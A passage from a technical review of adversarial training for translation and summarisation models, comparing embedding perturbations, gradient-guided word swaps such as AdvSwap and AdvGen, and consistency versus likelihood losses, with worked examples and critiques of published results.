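| Transformer, AdvT | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.04 / 25.16 | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.61 / 25.78 |
| Transformer, VAT | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.95 / 26.00 | 29.62 / 25.88 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

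Sato and colleagues conclude that perturbing both sides was consistently best. That holds in three of the four rows, but the LSTM with AdvT did slightly better when only the encoder input was perturbed. Perturbing only the decoder input made the LSTM worse under either loss. For the Transformer with VAT, perturbing the encoder input alone raised the score by 0.8 points on each test set, and perturbing the decoder input as well added only 0.18 and 0.06. Differences that small could be due to chance, even with five models per score, so the evidence is much stronger for perturbing the encoder input than for also perturbing the decoder input.

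VAT on both sides also improved the Transformer in every other direction they tried. Across German-English and French-English, both ways, the gains ranged from 0.69 to 1.22 BLEU points. They then added training data by back-translation, which uses a model to translate target-language text into artificial source sentences. With this extra data, the gains from VAT were mostly larger, between 0.85 and 1.67 points, so the method did more than compensate for a shortage of data.

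The benefit was smaller on larger datasets. Takase and Kiyono trained on 4.5 million English-German pairs and averaged BLEU over seven years of news test sets. The perturbations added 0.13 points for a standard-size Transformer and 0.46 for a larger one. With 20 million back-translated pairs and a still larger model, the gain was 0.41. The gain was 0.87 on a German-English dataset of 160,000 pairs, much like the one Sato and colleagues had used.

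### How AdvGrad builds a perturbed pair

Wu and colleagues adapted the method to BART. They took the update step from FreeLB, which combines a random start, a step along the normalised gradient and a projection. For a training pair of an article $x$ and a reference summary $y$, AdvGrad works as follows:

1. Draw a random number between −0.01 and 0.01 for every entry of every embedding. This gives a noise $\delta_x$ for the article and a noise $\delta_y$ for the decoder input.
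2. Run BART on the clean embeddings and on the noisy ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the NLL on the clean pair plus the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, taken in both directions and added up.
3. Backpropagate $\mathcal{L}_o$. This gives the gradients for the model's parameters, which AdvSeq saves for the eventual update, and the gradients $g_x$ and $g_y$ with respect to the two noises.
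4. Move each noise by a distance of $\alpha=0.4$ along its own normalised gradient.
5. If the result is longer than $\epsilon=0.2$, shrink it to that length without changing its direction.
6. Add the two results to the clean embeddings to get the perturbed pair.

Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$\delta_x'=\Pi_{\|\delta_x\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_x+\alpha\,\frac{g_x}{\|g_x\|_F}\right),$$

and the formula for $\delta_y'$ is the same with $y$ in place of $x$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which is simply the length of the vector that joins all the embeddings. BART then trains to make the same predictions on the perturbed pair as on the clean one.

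In the two-dimensional example, suppose the noise is (−0.005, 0.01) and the gradient is again (3, 4). The step adds $0.4\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.24,\,0.32)$, which gives (0.235, 0.33), a vector of length about 0.405. Shrinking it to length 0.2 gives (0.116, 0.163), almost the same as the (0.12, 0.16) from the formula without noise. The step is twice the allowed length, so if the noise is small, the result always lies on the edge of the ball, close to the direction of the gradient.

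The noise adds variety, but more importantly, it keeps the gradients $g_x$ and $g_y$ from being zero. In the published formula, the NLL part of $\mathcal{L}_o$ uses only clean embeddings, so both gradients come entirely from the KL part. Without the noise, the two passes would give identical predictions, apart from accidental differences, and the KL divergence would be at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

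Miyato and colleagues also began virtual adversarial training from a small random vector. When the perturbation $\delta$ is small, the symmetric KL divergence is approximately $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The gradient of this approximation is $2F\delta$, so computing it multiplies the noise by $F$, which stretches the noise's components in sensitive directions. Repeating this multiplication is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. AdvGrad in effect does one round, so its direction still depends on the initial noise.

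A search with more steps than AdvGrad's one would depend less on its starting point. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starting points on fine-tuned RoBERTa models and found that it converged to almost the same loss each time. They limited the perturbation to 1% of the embeddings' total length and used 2,000 steps when they measured the models' robustness.

Dropout complicates the search further. It switches off random parts of a network on each training pass, so a perturbation found for one version of the network is then applied to another. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the same parts switched off throughout the search. On RTE, a small textual entailment dataset, this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%. Wu and colleagues do not mention dropout in their description of AdvGrad.

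Wu and colleagues also list as a shortcoming that AdvGrad finds the perturbations for the two sides separately. Both gradients come from the same backward pass, but each side's step ignores how the other side is about to change. In a linear approximation this makes no difference, because the effects of the two perturbations add up and each side has its own bound. It can matter when the perturbations interact. For example, a perturbed article might make BART rely more on the summary so far, and a change to the decoder input would then increase the loss more than expected from its gradient. Wu and colleagues suggest that accounting for such relations could give better solutions.

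### How much of the perturbation is noise

Whether $\epsilon$ applies to a whole text or to each token matters a great deal in AdvGrad, as it did with the two versions of the translation formula. Wu and colleagues write that they constrain the norm "of a sequence", but read literally, this fits badly with their other settings.

A random number between −0.01 and 0.01 has a root mean square of $0.01/\sqrt{3}$, so a vector of $n$ such numbers has a length of about $0.01\sqrt{n/3}$. For one embedding of 1,024 numbers, the size used in BART-large, the length is about 0.18. For an article of 400 tokens, which has 409,600 numbers, it is about 3.7. The next table shows what happens to the noise during the step of 0.4 and the projection to 0.2. It assumes that the noise and gradient are at right angles, which is only approximately true because the gradient depends on the noise.

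| What the bound of 0.2 applies to | Length of the noise | Length after the step | Gradient's share of the squared length | First-order effect, compared with following the gradient exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | 0.18 | 0.44 | 82% | 91% |
| A whole summary of 25 tokens | 0.92 | 1.01 | 16% | 40% |
| A whole article of 400 tokens | 3.70 | 3.72 | 1% | 11% |

If the bound applies to each token, AdvGrad does roughly what its name suggests. If it applies to the whole article, the noise is 18 times too long before the gradient step, the step barely changes its direction, and the projection shrinks a vector that is still mostly noise. The gradient would still make some difference, since the perturbation would have 11% of the maximum effect, about 70 times what pure noise of the same length would typically achieve. But the final perturbation would be 18 times shorter than the random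 noise that BART had already received in step 2. That is hard to reconcile with AdvGrad's aim, which Wu and colleagues describe as searching for stronger perturbations than random ones.

FreeLB avoids the problem by dividing its starting noise by the square root of the number of entries, so the noise is never longer than $\epsilon$ at the start. With $\epsilon=0.2$, this would limit the noise in each entry to about ±0.006 if the bound applies to each token, or ±0.0003 if it applies to a whole 400-token article. AdvSeq's algorithm shows no such division, and its noise of ±0.01 is fairly close to the first limit but more than 30 times the second.

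The settings therefore make more sense if the bound applies to each token, despite the wording. Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't link to code that could show which reading is right, and the conference's record of it lists only a PDF. Anyone who reimplements AdvGrad has to choose, and for a 400-token article, a bound on each token allows a total perturbation 20 times as long as a bound on the whole sequence.

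The choice of reading also affects how to explain AdvGrad's results. Under the literal reading, much of the benefit from perturbing the article might come from random noise, while the perturbation of the shorter decoder input would be more adversarial. The closest comparison is with R3F, an earlier fine-tuning method that adds only random noise to the embeddings. On XSum, BART scored 37.24 in ROUGE-L with R3F and 37.81 with AdvGrad. AdvGrad improves on R3F, but the two methods differ in more than the use of the gradient, so this result does not show which reading is right.

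### Perturbed embeddings and meaning

A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, so readers cannot judge whether the article's meaning has changed. Wu and colleagues consider the meaning of the perturbed pair preserved because the perturbation is small. Zhu and colleagues also keep the perturbation's norm small and assume that the model's prediction should not change. They consider word replacements hard to verify without human judges, and they prefer perturbing embeddings because they want the effects of adversarial training and do not need readable examples.

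A small distance between embeddings is weak evidence of similar meaning. In the classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences. When a model classifies film reviews, a perturbation chosen to raise the loss might move the embedding of "good" part of the way towards "bad", and the model would still be trained to predict the original label. Adversarial training helped in this case, moving "bad" down to 19th place. But in summarisation, if the embeddings of "aeroplane" and "aeroplanes" are close together, the training may teach BART to write the same summary for both, even where the number of aircraft matters.

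Zhu and colleagues also call their embedding perturbations strictly stronger than changes to the text, because the perturbations can reach points that no word occupies. This claim ignores the bound on the perturbations, since replacing one word with another can move an embedding much further than $\epsilon$. A model that is stable within the ball may therefore still fail when a real word changes.

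Takase and Kiyono tested this with their larger Transformer by replacing some of the words in the source sentences with random words from the vocabulary. With 10% of the words replaced, average BLEU was 17.80 for the ordinary model and 18.08 for the one trained with adversarial embedding perturbations. The second model also scored higher on clean text, 27.34 against 26.88, so both lost about 34%. The test is crude because a random replacement usually changes the meaning. These models were also not pretrained. But another model, which Takase and Kiyono trained on sentences with some words replaced by words with similar embeddings, lost only 15%, dropping from 27.37 on clean text to 23.13 with 10% of the words replaced.

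## Swapping words along the gradient

Training a model on real replacement words means choosing them from a vocabulary of tens of thousands at every position in the text. Running the model on each candidate would take far too long. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues showed in *HotFlip* (2017) that one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all the candidates.

Let $\mathbf{g}_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the word $x_i$. Replacing $x_i$ with another word $w$ moves the embedding from $e(x_i)$ to $e(w)$, so the loss changes by about

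$$\Delta L\approx\mathbf{g}_i^{\top}\big(e(w)-e(x_i)\big).$$

This is the same approximation as for perturbed embeddings, except that the new embedding must be that of an actual word. Multiplying the gradients by the table of embeddings gives a score for every word at every position. Michel and colleagues note that this takes no more computation than the model uses to compute next-word scores.

The approximation works best for small changes, and swapping a token can be a large one. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tested it in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, using a German-English translator that reads single characters. They changed one character in every word and compared the predicted rise in the loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the predictions varied less than the actual increases. The gradient therefore predicts fairly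 well which changes do more harm, but predicts the amount of harm less well. The correlation may be different for whole words in BART.

HotFlip also provides some evidence that training on real swaps is worthwhile. Its attack on a character-level news classifier succeeded on 98% of examples after ordinary training. Training on random character changes reduced this to 96%, training on perturbed embeddings to 87%, and training on swaps chosen by gradient to 69%. The last method also reduced the error on unmodified news from 8.27% to 7.65%. It had an advantage against the attack, which used the same kind of swap.

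### Dot product or cosine

Suppose the gradient at some position is (3, 4) and there are two candidate words. Candidate A's embedding differs from the original word's by (0.3, 0.4), and candidate B's differs by (2, 0).

| Candidate | Difference from the original | Distance | Dot product with the gradient | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

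The dot product is the predicted rise in the loss, and it is larger for B. It equals the cosine multiplied by the distance and by the length of the gradient, and B's distance is four times A's, which outweighs its worse direction. The cosine leaves out the distance, so it is higher for A. Choosing by dot product therefore gives the stronger attack, as long as the approximation holds over such a distance, but it tends to pick words that are far from the original and may be barely related to it.

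The dot product ignores how close a candidate is to the original word. At a given position, the original word's embedding subtracts the same amount from every candidate's score, so it doesn't affect their ranking, as *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) points out. The cosine depends on the original word, but it doesn't favour nearby candidates either. A third candidate that differed from the original by (6, 8) would also have a cosine of 1.0, though it is 20 times as far away as A. Both measures therefore need a separate constraint to keep the meaning close, usually a short list of allowed candidates.

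A short list of candidate words weakens the attack. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.04. If the candidates lie in directions unrelated to the gradient, the best of ten will have a cosine of about 0.07 with it on average, and the best of 46,000 about 0.19. Real embeddings are less random than this, but the estimate suggests that most of a swap's movement is perpendicular to the gradient, even when the attack uses the gradient to choose the word.

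### AdvGen

AdvGen, the translation method of Cheng and colleagues, uses a language model to list the candidates and the cosine to choose among them. It alters a source sentence in four steps:

1. Compute the translation loss on the clean sentence pair, and its gradient for the source words.
2. Draw a fixed share of the positions at random, with equal probability. The share was 25% for Chinese to English and 15% for the smaller of two English-German models.
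3. For each position, list the ten most probable words according to a bidirectional language model, which uses the context on both sides. Remove the original word if it is on the list.
4. Choose the candidate whose difference from the original word has the highest cosine with the gradient.

The language model trains on the source half of the same translation data and shares its embeddings with the translation model. Cheng and colleagues use it partly to save computation and partly to keep the replacement word close in meaning to the original.

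*Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, 2019) gives an example of a change that a translation model should withstand. In a German sentence about witnesses who refuse to testify to a committee, "geladenen" is replaced with "vorgeladenen", which also means "summoned". In the first translation a spokesman makes an announcement, but in the second the committee makes it and the spokesman is missing. Cheng calls the first translation correct, but it also contains an error: the spokesman is being taken to court, whereas in the German he is going to court himself.

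A language model ranks words by how well they fit the context, so its top candidates may not be synonyms. They could easily include "she" as a replacement for "he", the swap in Cheng and colleagues' opening example.

AdvGen then alters the decoder input. It runs the translator on the attacked source sentence $\mathbf{x}'$ and takes the gradient of $-\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}')$ with respect to the decoder input embeddings. The changes on the decoder side therefore depend on those on the source side, unlike in AdvGrad.

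The positions are no longer equally likely. AdvGen favours output words that depend on the changed source words, as measured by the translator's attention weights $M_{ij}$ between source word $i$ and output word $j$:

$$P(j)=\frac{\sum_i M_{ij}\,\delta(x_i,x_i')}{\sum_k\sum_i M_{ik}\,\delta(x_i,x_i')}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the source word has changed and 0 otherwise. Suppose an output has three words, whose attention weights on the changed source words sum to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. The total is 1.6, so AdvGen draws the three positions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. It alters half of the positions for Chinese-to-English translation.

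The candidates for the decoder input come from a mixture of two models, with $\lambda=0.5$:

$$Q(z)=\lambda\,P_{\text{lm}}(z\mid\mathbf{z}_{<i},\mathbf{z}_{>i})+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{mt}}(z\mid\mathbf{z}_{<i},\mathbf{x}')$$

The language model supplies words that fit the surrounding output. The translation model supplies words it might generate from the attacked sentence, since these are the mistakes it would have to continue from in use. The method again uses cosine similarity to choose among the ten most probable candidates. The translation model then trains to predict the original reference from the altered source and the altered decoder input.

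### AdvSwap

AdvSwap, the part of AdvSeq that swaps words, chooses its positions by importance instead of at random and leaves the decoder input alone. Wu and colleagues first fix a target $\mathcal{Y}$, which is either the whole reference text or a few spans of it, and then look for the input tokens that matter most for generating it. They use two rules:

- *Gradient ranking* takes the tokens whose gradients have the largest norm. A large norm means that a small move of the embedding in the worst direction would raise the loss steeply.
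- *Word overlap* takes the input tokens that also occur in $\mathcal{Y}$.

For summaries and dialogue, AdvSwap uses the whole reference and ranks tokens by gradient, with a setting of 0.15. The formula defines this setting as a percentage, but 0.15 must mean 15% of the tokens, since 0.15% of a 400-token article would be less than one token. For tables of facts, AdvSwap draws two random spans of the biography that share words with the table and selects the shared words. The biography mostly copies its facts from the table, so shared words are a good sign of where a fact came from.

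AdvSwap then replaces each selected token $x_t$ with

$$\hat{x}_t=\underset{w\neq x_t}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(e(w)-e(x_t),\,\nabla_{e(x_t)}\mathcal{L}_o(x,\mathcal{Y})\big).$$

Wu and colleagues say that they search only the original token's neighbours in the embedding space, but their published formula runs over the whole vocabulary. They do not give the number of neighbours. The number matters because the cosine alone would not keep the search close to the original token, as candidate A and its distant twin at (6, 8) show.

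AdvSwap makes all its swaps at once using the same gradient, so it chooses each one as if the rest of the text stayed the same. AdvGen does this too, but it uses a language model to check that each candidate fits the original context, whereas a word's neighbours in AdvSwap are the same in every sentence.

Wu and colleagues also trained the full AdvSeq, which includes AdvGrad, with other selection rules. The usual rule comes first for each task:

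| Task | Target $\mathcal{Y}$ | Rule | BLEU or ROUGE-L | PARENT or FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKIPERSON | Spans | Word overlap | 30.37 | 57.33 |
| WIKIPERSON | Spans | Gradient ranking | 29.68 | 56.84 |
| WIKIPERSON | Whole reference | Word overlap | 31.43 | 56.59 |
| XSum | Whole reference | Gradient ranking | 37.81 | 24.67 |
| XSum | Whole reference | Word overlap | 37.37 | 24.17 |
| XSum | Spans | Gradient ranking | 37.56 | 24.24 |

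The scores for WIKIPERSON are BLEU and PARENT, and those for XSum are ROUGE-L and FactCC. Wu and colleagues conclude that identifying the responsible input words more precisely improves results, and the PARENT scores support this. When the target is the whole biography, word overlap selects every value in the table, so AdvSwap alters all the facts at once. Its PARENT score is then 56.59, lower than the 56.81 that AdvGrad achieves without swaps. With gradient ranking, the usual rule, AdvSwap scores 56.84, practically the same as AdvGrad. On this task, then, the swaps help only with gradient ranking, and badly chosen ones may do harm.

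By contrast, BLEU is highest when AdvSwap alters every fact. Wu and colleagues trust PARENT more because the reference biographies can contain facts missing from the table.

The differences on XSum are smaller, and one of the scores is doubtful. In the paper's main results, AdvSeq has a ROUGE-L of 37.69 and AdvGrad alone has 37.81. If 37.69 is right, the usual rule beats using spans by only 0.13 points. A gap that small could easily come from chance, and each setting has only one score.

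### When a swap changes the facts

Wu and colleagues publish a few of AdvSwap's altered training texts and describe them as preserving the original meaning. One is an XSum article about a boy who lost the sight in one eye during a school rehearsal, when a girl with a wand struck him. Many of the swaps are trivial, such as "Fairy" for "fairy". Others delete a space, as in "atthe", perhaps because AdvSwap replaced a token that includes a leading space with one that does not. The following swaps do more damage:

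| Original | After AdvSwap |
|---|---|
| The accident happened | The accidents happened |
| the County Londonderry school | The Londond school |
| struck by a girl holding a wand | strike girls holding a Wand |
| not likely to behave in an inappropriate way | not likely behaves InAn Way |

The last of these words matters to the story because the judge dismissed the claim partly on the evidence that the girl was unlikely to behave inappropriately. Without it, the phrase hardly means anything. The example also shows that choosing neighbouring swaps separately can destroy the original grammar without putting anything coherent in its place.

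AdvSwap does slightly less damage to the tables. In the two published examples, it leaves all the dates intact and mostly changes capitalization. But it also turns Kevin Wheatley into "Kevin wheatleys", New South Wales into "New South Welsh", and the genre "Landscape painting" into "Land Painting".

BART then has to make the same predictions from the altered text as from the original. That is reasonable for "Fairy", but for "Londond" or "Land Painting" it rewards the model for supplying a fact that the input no longer states, which is close to the invention of facts that AdvSeq aims to reduce. A little of this may be harmless or even useful, as when a reader recognises a misspelt name, but a model that learns to correct names could also change an unusual name that was right.

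Following the gradient makes swaps that change the meaning more likely. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the original output, but a word that changes the facts can make a different output correct. If the candidates include both a synonym and a word with a different meaning, the word with a different meaning will often raise the loss more.

### Constraints on the swaps

The most direct remedy is to restrict the candidate replacements. When Michel and colleagues allowed any word in the vocabulary, the attack replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building") in a French question. With three swaps per sentence, similarity to the original averaged 0.73 for unrestricted swaps, 0.77 for nearest neighbours and 0.88 for letter swaps. Swapping in a nearest neighbour is also a shorter move, which makes the first-order approximation more reliable.

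For the letter swaps, their program still uses the gradient to choose which words to alter. It exchanges two adjacent letters in the middle of each word until the result is no longer in the vocabulary. If this fails or the word is too short, it repeats the last letter.

They then trained an LSTM translator with three swaps in every sentence. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the loss that comes from altered sentences, so at $\alpha=1$ the model never trains on a clean one. These are the results from French to English:

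| Training | $\alpha$ | BLEU on clean text | Share of chrF lost under letter-swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0 | 35.28 | 23.6% |
| Any word | 1 | 33.96 | 25.7% |
| Any word | 0.5 | 35.25 | 24.9% |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 35.33 | 15.7% |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 35.63 | 16.1% |

Training on unrestricted swaps lowered the quality on clean text at $\alpha=1$, probably because the reference was often no longer a correct translation of the altered sentence. Mixing in clean sentences restored the quality, but the model was still slightly less robust to letter swaps than one without adversarial training. Training on letter swaps did not lower the quality on clean text, and it reduced the damage from the same kind of attack by about a third. Michel and colleagues did not train a model on nearest-neighbour swaps, so their experiment does not show how well the constraint in AdvSwap works.

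HotFlip's rules for whole words are stricter. The two embeddings must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and both words must be the same part of speech. The rules also exclude stop words and other forms of the same word, such as "accidents" for "accident". Under these rules, the attack fooled a classifier on only 41 examples from a set of film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This suggests that the strongest swaps often change the meaning. More swaps may still be available for training, which can also use those that fail to fool the model.

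*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) adapted AdvGen's rule to summarisation with BART and added several safeguards. Its method, SummAttacker, replaces the word with the highest attention weight over all decoding steps, skipping the names of people and places. The candidate replacements come from BART itself and include whole words that consist of several tokens. SummAttacker removes stop words and antonyms from the candidates, then chooses among the rest by cosine similarity.

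These filters would have prevented the swap of "Londonderry", but they cannot catch every change of meaning. In one example, "party" replaces "government" in a sentence about President Obama's economic policies, and BART's summary says he urged voters to back the policies of the GOP, the opposing party. The summary is wrong, but the swap also changed whose policies the sentence described. Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that had become worse and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals, so some of the failures may come more from unfamiliar words than from the direction of the gradient.

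### Mixed embeddings and a second translator

A year after AdvGen, three of its developers and a colleague called its altered sentences unnatural and proposed a softer version. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvAug*, create two altered versions of the same sentence pair and mix their embeddings position by position:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i)=\lambda\,e(x_i')+(1-\lambda)\,e(x_i'')$$

They do the same for the decoder input. The weight $\lambda$ is random but usually fairly close to one half. If each version replaces 25% of the words independently, about 56% of the positions keep the original word in both versions, 38% have a replacement in only one, and 6% have a replacement in both. So at most of the altered positions, the mixture lies roughly halfway between the original word and its replacement. This makes the swap milder, but the result is no longer readable text.

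On five Chinese-English test sets, the average BLEU score was 43.3 for an ordinary Transformer, 45.0 for AdvGen and 46.7 with the mixed adversarial sentences. It rose to 47.1 when AdvAug also mixed the embeddings of unrelated training sentences. The AdvGen scores come from the 2019 experiments, where the ordinary Transformer averaged about half a point less, so the advantage over AdvGen may be slightly smaller than it looks. Training on the two altered versions without mixing them gave no gain over AdvGen, which suggests that the mixing matters. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) uses a related mixture to fine-tune speech translators with adversarial text, so it doesn't need adversarial recordings.

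Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, use a second translator, working in the opposite direction, to protect the meaning. Both translators share one table of embeddings for the source language. The method freezes everything else and changes this table to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_1+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_2,$$

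where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the loss of the forward translator, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the loss of the backward translator, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The forward translator gets worse while the backward one has to keep reproducing the source sentence. In a test from Chinese to English, 15 rounds of this reduced the forward BLEU score from 22.8 to 10.9, but the backward score only from 36.0 to 32.4.

The method then alters 30% of the tokens in each training sentence. It deletes a fifth of these and replaces each of the others with the token whose old embedding is closest to the original token's new embedding. The backward translator constrains the embedding table as a whole, so the method doesn't check whether each altered sentence keeps its meaning, and a deletion can easily remove a fact.

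Tan and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on ordinary nearest-neighbour replacements and deletions, without the attack on the embeddings. They altered 30% of the tokens in the test sentences, again mostly by nearest-neighbour replacement, and measured the share of BLEU that each model lost:

| Direction | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary neighbours | Two translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 25% | 15% | 12% |
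| German to English | 44% | 40% | 37% |
| French to English | 50% | 46% | 45% |

The ordinary neighbours account for more than half of the improvement in all three directions, and the attack adds one to three percentage points. The test noise closely resembles the ordinary replacements used in training, which should favour the simpler method, so the small extra gain from the two translators is probably real.

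## The loss used on perturbed samples

Perturbing embeddings or swapping words changes only what goes into the model. Training also needs a target for the perturbed sample, and the methods use one of two. AdvGen demands the reference text, so its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from standard fine-tuning, computed on the perturbed input $x'$ and the perturbed decoder input $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y'_{<t},x')$$

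AdvSeq demands the prediction that the model made on the clean pair. This is a consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(\cdot\mid y'_{<t},x'),\;p(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added up.

Suppose the reference summary begins "A light aircraft", and the model is predicting the third word from a vocabulary of only three words. Given the clean article, it assigns "aircraft" a probability of 0.5, "plane" 0.4 and "lorry" 0.1. The table shows both losses for three possible predictions on the perturbed article.

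| Prediction on the perturbed article | aircraft | plane | lorry | NLL | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Same as on the clean article | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Almost certain of the reference | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.97 |

The NLL is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to "aircraft", although "plane" would be just as good. The consistency loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over the two acceptable words as it did before the perturbation. The gradients differ in the same way. Starting from the disturbed prediction, the NLL pushes the model's score for "aircraft" up by 0.70 and the scores for "plane" and "lorry" down by 0.30 and 0.40. The consistency loss, with the clean prediction held fixed, pushes "aircraft" up by 0.45, "plane" up by 0.28, and only "lorry" down.

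Label smoothing, which Wu and colleagues use in fine-tuning, softens the NLL a little by moving a tenth of the target probability from the reference word to the vocabulary as a whole. But it spreads that tenth evenly, so "lorry" gets as much of it as "plane".

The consistency loss copies the model's mistakes. If the model prefers "lorry" on the clean article, the loss trains it to prefer "lorry" on the perturbed one too. A model that ignored its input would have a consistency loss of zero. Methods that use this loss therefore also keep the NLL on clean examples. Neither loss helps when a swap has changed the facts, because both still train the model to give the old answer.

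### The ablation on XSum

Wu and colleagues trained AdvGrad on XSum with and without the consistency loss. They also fine-tuned BART with FreeLB and with FreeAT, two older methods that use the NLL on perturbed embeddings.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 45.20 | 21.90 | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 |
| AdvGrad without consistency loss | 45.25 | 21.98 | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |
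| FreeLB | 45.25 | 21.98 | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |
| FreeAT | 45.51 | 22.08 | 37.16 | 23.23 | 45.16 |
| AdvGrad | 46.13 | 22.72 | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 |

AdvGrad beats standard fine-tuning by 0.93 ROUGE-L points with the consistency loss, but by only 0.01 without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that this KL term is crucial, and it seems to matter more than any other part of AdvGrad on this dataset.

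The second and third rows are identical in all five scores, so they almost certainly describe the same model. AdvGrad computes its perturbation from the gradient of the KL term alone, so removing that term also removes the perturbation. To run the ablation, Wu and colleagues had to move the NLL onto the perturbed embeddings, which makes the ablated model more or less FreeLB.

So the paper has only one experiment on this question, not two that agree. The comparison also changes several things at once. The version without the KL term drops the consistency losses on both the adversarial sample and random noise, and it builds its perturbations from a different gradient. If the row is FreeLB in its original form, the number of search steps and the size of the starting noise may differ as well. R3F, which uses a consistency loss on random noise, gains 0.36 points, so consistency on noise alone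 could account for a little over a third of AdvGrad's gain.

Wu and colleagues also write that training on adversarial samples with the NLL does not benefit BART. FreeAT is a partial exception, since it gains 0.28 points of ROUGE-L but loses 0.73 points of QuestEval. Their claim fits the results better on CNN/DM, a second collection of news articles with summaries, where ROUGE-L is 40.79 for standard fine-tuning, 40.75 for FreeAT, 40.83 for FreeLB and 41.36 for AdvGrad.

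### Why did the NLL work in translation?

The NLL on perturbed pairs improved translation in AdvGen, although it did nothing for BART. Cheng and colleagues add four losses with equal weight: the NLL on the clean sentence pair, the NLL on the perturbed pair, and the losses of the two language models that propose replacement words. On their Chinese-English validation set, the clean loss alone gave a BLEU score of 44.59. Adding the language models, which share their embeddings with the translator, raised it to 45.08. Adding the NLL on perturbed pairs raised it by another 1.87 points, to 46.95.

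The two experiments differ in at least three ways. AdvGen trains its translator from scratch, perturbs real words instead of embeddings, and translates instead of summarising. Other results make it hard to attribute the whole difference in outcome to any one of these.

In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) started with recurrent translators they had trained from scratch on clean text. They then randomly replaced about 20% of the words in each source sentence, favouring replacements with similar embeddings, and trained on the results with the NLL. They mention the KL divergence as an alternative but did not use it.

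Their method, adversarial stability training, has another part that works on the encoder. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives the encoder's vectors $G(\cdot)$ and has to judge whether they came from a clean sentence $x$ or a perturbed one $x'$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=-\log D(G(x))-\log\big(1-D(G(x'))\big).$$

The discriminator trains to lower this loss and the encoder trains to raise it, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that look the same for both sentences. "Adversarial" here refers to the two networks' opposing objectives, not to the perturbations, which are random. This consistency requirement is stricter than AdvSeq's because the vectors inside the model must be similar, while AdvSeq requires only similar final predictions.

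| Losses | BLEU, Chinese to English |
|---|---|
| NLL on clean sentences | 41.38 |
| NLL on clean sentences, encoder loss | 41.91 |
| NLL on perturbed sentences only | 42.20 |
| NLL on clean and perturbed sentences | 42.93 |
| All three | 43.57 |

The NLL on perturbed sentences accounts for most of the improvement, and the encoder loss adds 0.64 points. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, but the result suggests that a model can benefit from this loss after it has learned its task. Training the encoder and discriminator against each other was unstable, and BLEU fell by up to about 7 points at the start before recovering. The AdvGen paper later reported that the method, run on a Transformer, scored 45.78 on the same validation set, about halfway between the ordinary model and AdvGen.

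The second difference, between words and embeddings, has some support. Cheng and colleagues found that models quickly adapt to gradient-based changes to embeddings, and that these changes often gave lower BLEU than word replacements. But the NLL on perturbed embeddings helps translation a little. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, compared it with a consistency loss on three small datasets. The NLL improved BLEU by 0.7 points from English to Vietnamese, 0.1 from German to English and 0.6 from French to English, while the consistency loss improved it by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7. Sato and colleagues' Transformer also gained more from the KL divergence than from the NLL when they perturbed both sides.

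Zuo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to label leakage. A perturbation that raises the NLL depends on the reference text, so the perturbed input contains information about the correct answer that the model can learn to use. AdvGrad mostly avoids this because its KL term doesn't use the next reference word, although the decoder input still contains the earlier ones. AdvSwap is more prone to leakage because its gradient includes the NLL on the clean text.

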